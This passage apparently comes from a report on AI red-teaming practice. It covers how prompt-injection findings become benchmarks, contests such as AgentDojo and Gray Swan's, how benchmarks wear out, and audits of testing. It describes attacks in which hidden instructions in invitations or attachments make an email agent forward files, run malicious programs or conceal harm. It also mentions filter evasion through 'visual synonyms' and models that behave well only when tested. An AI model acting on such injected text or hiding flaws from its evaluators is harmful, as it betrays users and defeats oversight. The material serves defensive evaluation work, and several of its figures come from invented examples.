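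Both methods search for failures while tracking how much the search has changed the odds of finding one. Ordinary red-teamers search without tracking this, so if they find nothing, they cannot use the number of messages they sent to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. How much their clean result proves depends only on how often they detect failures that exist.

Adaptive testing may not help at all against a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. Kaur argues that such tests, however many are run, can together reveal no more than the model's one response to being tested can.

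Red teams can at least estimate whether they have stopped too early. *STADS* (2018) proposes a way to do this for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Testers estimate the chance that the next input will make the software do something new. In one example, that chance had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours.

The email company could sort 1,000 of the assistant's responses to random attacks into kinds of behaviour. If 12 kinds appear only once, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next response will be of a new kind at 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate assumes that the attacks keep coming from the same source, so it suits automated attacks better than human testers, who may stop finding anything new because they have run out of ideas.

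## Turning red-team findings into benchmarks, and attacking them again

Suppose a red-teamer finds that a calendar invitation can make the email assistant forward a contract to a stranger. The developers train the assistant to ignore such invitations, and the flaw disappears. Six months later, the company replaces the assistant's language model, and the flaw returns. By then the red-teamer is working on something else, and nobody tries an invitation again. If the company had turned the attack into a permanent test, it could have caught the flaw overnight.

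### From one attack to a permanent test

The company could follow the finding through eight steps.

1. Record it. The tester saves the invitation, everything the assistant did, and the assistant's version and settings. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's red-teamers often also give each finding a category and a risk level, with notes on how they chose the level.
2. Confirm it. A colleague sends the same invitation 50 times, and the assistant forwards the contract 15 times. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, accepted attacks in one contest only if they worked in every one of several test cases. That rule screens out lucky runs, but the email company should be less strict, because an attack that works 30% of the time is dangerous.
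3. Generalise it. The team writes 60 variants, ten for each of six places where an instruction could hide: an invitation, an attachment, a shared document, an email signature, a file name and a voicemail transcript. It also writes 60 harmless messages of the same kinds, so that an assistant that ignores everything cannot pass.
4. Write the scoring rule. The assistant fails if the mailbox log shows that a file left without the user's approval.
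5. Add the variants to the permanent test. The company first checks that they reproduce the flaw by running them on the flawed version, which fails 18 of the 60.
6. Repair the assistant. The developers see only 40 of the variants, from four of the six families.
7. Rerun the whole test on the repaired version.
8. Send people to attack the repaired version and look for anything the test misses.

The invented results below show why the company kept two families from its developers.

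| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 40 variants the developers saw | 12 | 0 |
| Failures on the 20 variants they did not see | 6 | 5 |
| Harmless messages handled correctly, out of 60 | 58 | 57 |

The repair appears to work perfectly on the variants the developers could study, but it has barely helped with the others. The developers have probably taught the assistant to distrust four kinds of document without fixing the underlying flaw, which is that it follows instructions from anyone whose text it reads. If they had seen all 60 variants, the company might have recorded a perfect score and learned about the problem from a customer.

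### How OpenAI automated its findings

After a campaign, a team must first decide which findings are failures. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge. OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, OpenAI has to write one or change how it wants the model to behave.

For example, red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when speaking. OpenAI then set a simple standard, that the assistant should use only its preset voices. It could then build a test that detects any other voice. The red-teamers' recordings also contained many voices and accents, so OpenAI used them to create tests of the model's abilities and refusals with different speakers.

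For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the red-teamers' prompts as examples and had it write the variants. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through another language model, which can refuse or rewrite them. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether this model had refused each forbidden prompt or changed it enough.

Having a model write variants is fast and cheap, whereas Ahmad and colleagues say human red-teaming takes a lot of time and money. But the model's variants will probably stay close to the kind of text it usually produces. If a similar model also grades the results, it may miss the unusual attacks that the first model failed to write. Red-teamers working on an earlier version of DALL-E got sexual images past its defences with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. A check of the request alone could miss these.

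Some findings lead to a new question instead of a list of variants. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write text in encoded forms such as Base64. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it.

OpenAI has since automated the attacks as well. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), a red-teaming model called GPT-Red generated attacks for tests of GPT-5.6. The Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of the attacks sent directly in the chat. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the average failure rate was 3.77%. A model like GPT-Red can write new attacks for every release, so there is no fixed list to leak, but the attacks are limited to the kinds that one model can produce.

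### From 11% to 81%

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early demonstration of how a benchmark and a red team can improve each other. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent is doing a legitimate task for its user when it comes across text with instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them.

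CAISI tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with AISI, its British counterpart. The red-teamers developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in.

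Both tests used the same model. The most successful attack designed before the model existed worked 11% of the time, while the most successful attack by people who had studied the model worked 81% of the time. An average attack of either kind would do worse. A company that had bought the model because of the first figure would have badly overestimated its safety against a determined attacker.

The red-teamers could start quickly because AgentDojo already had simulated tools, benign tasks, a way to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and older attacks for comparison. It also had enough tasks for the team to set some aside for testing, and those tests showed that the new attacks did not depend on the details of the tasks used to develop them.

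CAISI's staff improved AgentDojo too, spending several days repairing bugs in its scenarios and adding three kinds of harmful task. These required the agent to run a stranger's program on the user's computer, send out large amounts of the user's data, or send personalised fraudulent emails to people the user was about to meet. The agent often carried out these tasks. CAISI published its improvements so that other researchers could use them.

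CAISI also examined how an average score can hide large differences in how often attacks succeed. Its five attack tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent often ran a malicious program and seldom carried out a large theft of data. A company should worry most about the program, which is both likely and serious, but it should still take the theft more seriously than the harmless email.

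When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. Some combinations of attack and task must therefore have been very unlikely to work, even with many repeated tries.

The study covered one model, which is now out of date. CAISI also held back user tasks rather than types of attack, so it tested whether the attacks would work in unfamiliar situations. It did not test whether a model trained to resist these attacks would also resist the next red team's, which would take another round of red-teaming.

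### A contest that became a benchmark

A single red team cannot attack every new model, but public contests can bring in hundreds of testers at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, so each success cost less than $5 in prize money.

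The contest had 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack had to make the agent do harm and hide it. For example, one attack had to make an assistant that sorted a user's email mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked what the agent had done, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message revealed the attack.

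Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers might succeed less often, because the contestants could read the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off their filters. But some real attackers can continue the conversation after the agent responds, which the contestants could not do.

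Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a fairly strong link is also possible. The developer seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

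The organisers then built a benchmark from up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran these against the 13 models and two others. Many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they had first succeeded, which is a good reason to confirm each finding before adding it to a test.

The benchmark includes 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack. On each of the other models, these attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest models to hijack, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that can collect only a few attacks should therefore get them from the hardest model its testers can break. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 make up less than 2% of the benchmark, so a model could get a very good overall score and still be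 vulnerable to most of them.

Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They suggest that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks, and if that person had worked on something else, the benchmark might not have covered this weakness.

A benchmark like this also favours models released after the contest, since it contains no attacks designed for them. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, and 16% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks designed for the older model can explain only part of this difference. At most 369 of the attacks, nine for each scenario, were designed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, about 36% of the remaining attacks must also have worked on that model. Gemini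 3 Pro was probably more robust, but the comparison exaggerates the difference.

### Gray Swan's tracker

By December 2026, Gray Swan had made this exchange routine. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and run them on new models, and the company keeps the benchmark items private so they don't end up in training data. Its public contests supply attacks. Since September 2024, it has held 19 contests, which produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models.

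The newest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model in 157,308 attempts, or 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model.

The benchmark results vary even more. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 prompt-injection attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The test still separates weak models from strong ones, but it may soon be less useful for ranking the best, since Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5%, was practically level with Argon.

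Private items stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them. Chouldechova and colleagues caught the harmless requests in one jailbreak study only because they could read them. For the earlier contest, Dziemian and colleagues compromised by publishing the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They also offered to run the full benchmark for anyone who asked.

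Readers of the tracker have to trust Gray Swan, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers, including leading AI developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan therefore tests its own customers' models. It also uses data from its contests to train two products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal, so results that alarm other companies may help it sell protection.

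Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. Its results do not obviously favour its partners. Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection, even though Gray Swan is releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia. But the tracker's list of changes for 2 December includes a result for a version of the Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is also the name of a Gray Swan product, so the company appears to be grading its own work on a test whose items nobody else can see.

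### Why benchmarks wear out

Once nearly every model passes a safety benchmark, the remaining differences in scores may mean little. If one model gives 4 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts and another gives 9, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark made from successful attacks can also start at the opposite extreme, where almost every attack works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest with 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks worked. The organisers turned the best into a benchmark called ART, on which attacks initially succeeded almost every time. Such a benchmark becomes more informative as some models start to resist the attacks, then less informative once most of them do.

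Leaked prompts are harder to notice. Someone may post them online, or a developer may train on conversations in which red-teamers used them. The model then learns to refuse those prompts without getting better at resisting new ones.

Sharing attacks so that developers can repair their models has the same effect. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the contest attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the benchmark contains many of the same attacks. Developers should repair flaws that red-teamers find, but a developer that trains on these attacks will get a better score even if its next model is just as easy to hijack in other ways.

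A developer can also train a model to do well on a benchmark without seeing any of the test items. If the developer knows that the benchmark sends only one message per conversation, it can concentrate on defending against single-message attacks and neglect those that build up over several messages.

An older leaderboard was vulnerable to all of these problems. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes a set of 1,000 single-message prompts written by ten full-time red-teamers. Scale ranked models by how many of their answers were seriously harmful. To make the comparison fair, the red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without any particular model in mind, and someone who had not seen any model's responses selected the prompts.

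That made it easier to compare models but also made the test weaker than a real attack, because attackers choose a target and study it. Scale acknowledged that the models its red-teamers had trained on most might have learned from those past attacks, or might be easier to break because the red-teamers knew them well. Even a carefully made set of prompts can soon stop being useful for ranking new models, and Scale marked the leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025.

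A company can test whether a benchmark has worn out by writing a second set of attacks in the same way as the first and running both sets on an old and a new model. Suppose the email company gets these attack success rates.

| | Original attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's assistant | 30% | 32% |
| This year's assistant | 2% | 25% |

Last year's assistant was released before the company wrote either set of attacks, so it cannot have learned from them. It does about equally badly on both sets, which suggests they are equally difficult. This year's assistant has improved a little, from 32% to 25%, and most of its apparent improvement on the original attacks comes from having learned from them.

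The comparison works only if the testers do not design the new attacks for this year's assistant. In the AgentDojo study, the red-teamers designed their attacks for the new model, so the rise from 11% to 81% cannot show how much the age of the old attacks mattered.

### When every test has the same source

Several tests that might seem independent now draw on Gray Swan's contests. The contests supply attacks for the company's benchmarks and train Shade. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used both ART and Shade to test Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI received data from the 2026 contest and plans to use it to improve its measurements, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

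Sharing good attacks makes all these tests stronger, but it can also leave them with the same gaps. If no contestant hides an instruction in a voicemail transcript, the benchmark will not include that attack, and an automated attacker that learned from the contestants may never try it. A model could then do well on both tests because neither included it.

Contest rules can create gaps too. The 2026 contest did not allow attacks that develop over a long conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single messages and with conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products, but others can easily check the result. A team that built its benchmark from single messages should therefore give its red-teamers time for long conversations.

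Another organisation's attacks can expose some of these gaps. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test built from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI, a non-profit, combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them all on each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons.

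FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts contributed most of them, 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. This suggests that human judgement helps even when a program assembles the attacks.

FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Its attacks recombine public tricks, so the two models that passed could still fail against a new trick. The test is also only partly independent of Gray Swan's, because contestants can read about the same public techniques. Still, a model doing well on both would be better evidence than a model doing well on two tests built on the same contest.

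### Keeping the test useful

The email company held back two families of attacks from its developers, and larger benchmarks can do the same. Holding back random attacks is not enough, because developers who had seen 50 of the 63 nearly identical attacks from the 2026 contest would find little new in the other 13. Dziemian and colleagues identified such groups by using a language model to convert each attack into a list of numbers and linking attacks whose lists were very similar. A company could use this method to make sure each group is either shown to developers or held back in full. It would also have to use the held-back families sparingly, because developers learn a little about what the families contain each time they see the score and change the assistant in response.

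New testers matter because a few people find a large share of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues observe that a small number of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Inviting the same experts every time would produce more of what they already do well. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 contest, with AI developers also contributing prize money, on a redesigned platform meant to attract people of all backgrounds. Newcomers will not help much if they copy the attacks that won last time, so the email company could ask some of them to read the whole benchmark and attack only what it leaves out.

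Testers also need a reason to look for something new. If a company pays the same for every successful attack, testers will earn the most by slightly rewording one that works. A larger reward for the first success of each kind would encourage them to look for other kinds.

Benchmarks also need to be updated on a schedule, before anyone can prove that they are no longer useful. Dziemian and colleagues say they will try to hold new contests and update their benchmark every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark has already reached version 2.0. A fixed schedule prevents a developer from keeping an old test because its models do well on it.

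Renewing the attacks makes it harder to compare scores over time. If the email assistant fails 4% of last quarter's attacks and 12% of this quarter's, the assistant may have become worse or the attacks may have become better. The company can find out by running the new attacks on last quarter's assistant. If that version also fails about 12%, the attacks are harder and the assistant has not changed much. The company therefore has to keep old versions of the assistant working, which takes some planning when another company supplies the language model and may withdraw it.

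The company should also keep the old attacks to catch flaws that return. Running 60 old variants overnight takes very few resources, so this is worth doing even if nobody has seen a failure for years.

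## Independent audits of how red-teaming is done

The email company states on its website that ten experts attacked its assistant for two weeks before release. A large customer wants to know whether this testing was worthwhile, so the company brings in an auditor. She reads the campaign plan, time sheets, saved conversations and list of repairs, and interviews the people involved, but makes few attacks of her own. She has to judge whether the campaign could have found the problems the experts were looking for, and what the company should do differently next time.

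### What the auditor examines

The auditor starts by comparing the threat model with what the testers did. The plan divided 800 hours among four threats.

| Threat | Hours planned | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in incoming messages | 400 | 170 |
| Private information sent to the wrong person | 200 | 90 |
| Users writing fraudulent messages | 100 | 540 |
| The assistant deleting files unasked | 100 | 0 |

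The testers had drifted towards fraudulent messages, where they succeeded easily. For the next campaign, the company should reserve hours for each threat, check halfway through how many hours each has received, and list in its report any threat that nobody tested.

The auditor then looks at who the testers were. Majumdar and colleagues cite research that most employees who do red-teaming know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English only. If a fifth of the company's customers write in Spanish and no tester reads it, the next team needs someone who does. Three of the ten testers had also built the safeguards they were attacking. They knew where to look but had a reason to hope they would find nothing. Next time they should brief the testers but not attack the safeguards themselves.

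To assess access and time, she can use the question bank from Feffer and colleagues to ask whether the testers' resources realistically matched an attacker's. They did not, because each tester had one mailbox and 50 attempts a day, while a criminal can open as many accounts as he likes. The next team should have the same freedom. She also asks when testing began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

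Scoring takes more work to check. The company reported that 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The auditor reads a random sample of 100 of the other 988 conversations and finds 3 successes that the judge missed. That suggests the judge missed about 30 successes, but with such a small sample, the number could be anywhere from about 6 to 84. In the next campaign, people should read a random sample of supposed failures every few days, while there is still time to replace the judge.

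To check the repairs, the auditor repeats the 12 successful attacks that the company reported, all of which it had marked as fixed. Four still work. The developers had closed each finding when they released a change, without trying the attack again. In future, the tester who found a flaw should close the finding, after repeating the attack and checking that the repair has not broken something else.

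Finally, she compares the records with the public claim that experts found "no serious weaknesses". The testers had attacked a version two months older than the one on sale and never tested whether it deleted files. Before the next campaign, the company should write down the claim it hopes to make and the evidence that would justify it, which Kaur's reporting template would help it do.

### Should red-teaming be part of an audit?

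People in computer security have long warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, because staff who expect a verdict may keep quiet about weaknesses. A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how that could happen. In October 2026, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, but employees who suspect it is true will probably tell an auditor less.

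In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues want red-teaming to be part of formal accountability, alongside outside audits, impact assessments and public consultation. Their policy brief for the research institute Data & Society draws on a public exercise at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns attacking eight language models, and judges accepted about half of their submissions as real failures. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, so the exercise was not designed to reveal unanticipated kinds of failure.

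Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, but works badly for contested ideas such as fairness. They also reject its use as a seal of approval, and want organisations to secure the staff and money for repairs before an exercise begins.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the warning from computer security is about how people behave during a campaign, while most of what Friedler and colleagues want happens before or after it. The email company could let its red-teamers and developers talk in confidence, then give the auditor the records once the repairs are finished. The auditor should judge the company on how well it searched and what it repaired, because marking it down for every flaw its testers found would encourage it to hire worse testers.

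### Scope and independence

*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) compares audits by their scope and independence. Bogen's team sorted what she estimates were hundreds of assessment efforts this way. Their scope ranges from open exploration to checking one precise fact. The auditors range from a developer's own staff to outsiders who have no contract with the developer and may be openly hostile to it. The table applies both dimensions to the email assistant.

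| Who examines the red-teaming | Scope | Independence | What the company or public gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Broad | Low | Credibility, and perhaps a willingness to embarrass the boss |
| A contracted evaluator working inside the company | Broad or focused | Moderate | Some of the evaluator's freedom to publish |
| Academics who buy an ordinary subscription | Broad or focused | High | Access to the plan, the time sheets and the failed attacks |
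| An auditor who checks one figure set by law | Specific | Moderate to high | Anything the figure leaves out |

New York City's Local Law 144, Bogen's example of auditing with a narrow scope, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a specific measure of bias. The results are easy to compare between companies, but these audits are unlikely to discover new forms of discrimination, and people still disagree about how meaningful the chosen measures are.

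The best position on this chart depends on the purpose. Internal red-teaming can find problems early enough to change the design, while an outside audit after release cannot. An outsider can speak freely but may be unable to tell whether the company's data are accurate or complete. The contracted evaluator is best suited to answer the customer's question about the two-week campaign, because only someone with the internal records could notice that nobody spent an hour testing file deletion.

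### What outside reviewers found

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The most instructive is its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

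METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Employees also read in the first line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a high level of capability in or out, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

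Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

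A red team makes the same mistake as the survey if it rereads only the attacks that its judge marked as successful, because its count of successful attacks can then only fall.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and months of public use had produced no credible report that it had. A developer can therefore be right about the risk without adequate evidence. A reader who checks only the conclusion would miss that the evidence was inadequate.

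The review led to at least one planned correction. METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, and published a second version of its review that took this into account. Similarly, in March, METR (2026) had reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The planned correction would not improve the survey itself. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1%, but these changes could help only the next survey.

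An earlier review of OpenAI's work had more effect on the testing itself, because METR was involved before the tests were finished. OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To imitate a malicious user, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. METR studied an early draft of the method and made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent (METR, 2025).

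One urgent recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the expert baseline, so a small error in it could affect whether OpenAI classified a model as high-risk. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training of the dangerous copies, and published results that helped distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

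An appendix to the model's documentation lists which recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it rejected. By its own count, OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17. METR's table lists 8 as adopted and another, on the criteria for calling a model high-risk, as partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them.

OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Every proposal had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had one passage removed that described differences between a confidential draft and the published paper. METR says this did not change its conclusions. Even so, the comparison with the Anthropic survey suggests that a company that can arrange only one outside review should do so while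 the testers can still change their plans.

### Rules that ask for more than tests can show

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to red-team them and document the testing. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and gives them 15 days to report a critical incident. It does not require the outside safety assessments that were in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

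*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it covers have converged on requiring tests, but that most do not address what counts as passing. Only two, New South Wales and India, mention testing whether people can stop or override a system.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of the company Lexsi Labs, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that some of these rules call for evidence that no behavioural test can supply. They examined 21 documents, including laws, voluntary codes, a UN resolution, the vetoed California bill and AI companies' safety frameworks.

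For each document, they asked what access to a model its accepted evidence assumes, and what access outside evaluators can routinely get. Their scale has five levels:

1. sending the model questions and reading its answers
2. reading the developer's documentation as well
3. examining some of the model's internal activity
4. full access to the model and its training
5. inspection by a state with legal powers.

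An "audit gap" exists when the evidence assumes more access than evaluators have. Seth and Sankarapu rate a gap amber if special access agreements could narrow it, and red if evaluators do not yet have the necessary access on any scale. They rate 16 documents amber and three red, including SB 53 and the EU's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment. They mention four red ratings in the text, but their table contains three. Only Singapore's testing framework is partly green, because it concentrates on properties that outsiders can measure, such as bias and resistance to specified inputs. The UN resolution has no rating.

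These ratings call for caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. For several of the amber documents, their table lists only the lowest level of access. Evaluators already have that access, so by Seth and Sankarapu's own definition there should be no gap. They find one because they interpret the documents as implying that a model has no hidden objectives. SB 53, for example, explicitly requires reports about risk, and they infer that these reports are meaningful only if developers can rule out hidden objectives.

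Their central argument does not depend on the ratings. If one email assistant secretly favours a supplier but behaves perfectly whenever it is tested, and another has no such habit, both will pass every behavioural test. A red team therefore cannot tell from a clean result which one it has.

Few models are likely to hide a flaw that well. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws in models and trained the models not to confess, an investigator that could only chat with them still identified the flaw in about a third of its attempts. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence about hidden objectives, though nobody knows how much they provide when a model conceals its objectives better. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are often adequate for simpler claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability.

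One proposal is that laws should state what behavioural tests can establish, and that evaluators who already have early access to models should also collect evidence from inside the models. In a pilot, a developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses requests for help with biological weapons, and support the claim in three ways.

- A probe, which is a simple program trained on the model's internal activity, would predict whether a request is one that the model should refuse.
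- Changing particular parts of that activity would have to weaken the refusals, which would show that those parts matter.
- A comparison with the model before safety training would have to show that the relevant activity had emerged during that training.

An outside verifier would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Neither side could lower the minimum standards. For example, given one request the model should refuse and one it should answer, the probe would have to rank them correctly at least 95% of the time.

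Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models. A developer might train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer, so they use three kinds of evidence to make that harder. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should demand less ambitious claims.

### Evaluators inside the companies

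In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of two of these arrangements. Its sources are Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and later accounts of Apollo Research's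 agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
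| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The change at Anthropic is substantial. When METR reviewed the employee survey in the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. METR can now also dispute a redaction in public. But Anthropic does not offer every evaluator these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish.

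Of the outside assessments at OpenAI, Transluce's is the closest to an audit of testing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation. The other assessments mainly examine models and safeguards. METR, for example, will search OpenAI's largest training run for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed.

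Critics say that OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the chosen organisations but argues that they do not have the access an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said that colleagues "help you find your blind spots".

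OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's complaint matters particularly for an audit of red-teaming. The auditor of the email assistant could see from the time sheets that nobody had tested file deletion, but would learn only by talking to the testers that a manager had told them to skip it.

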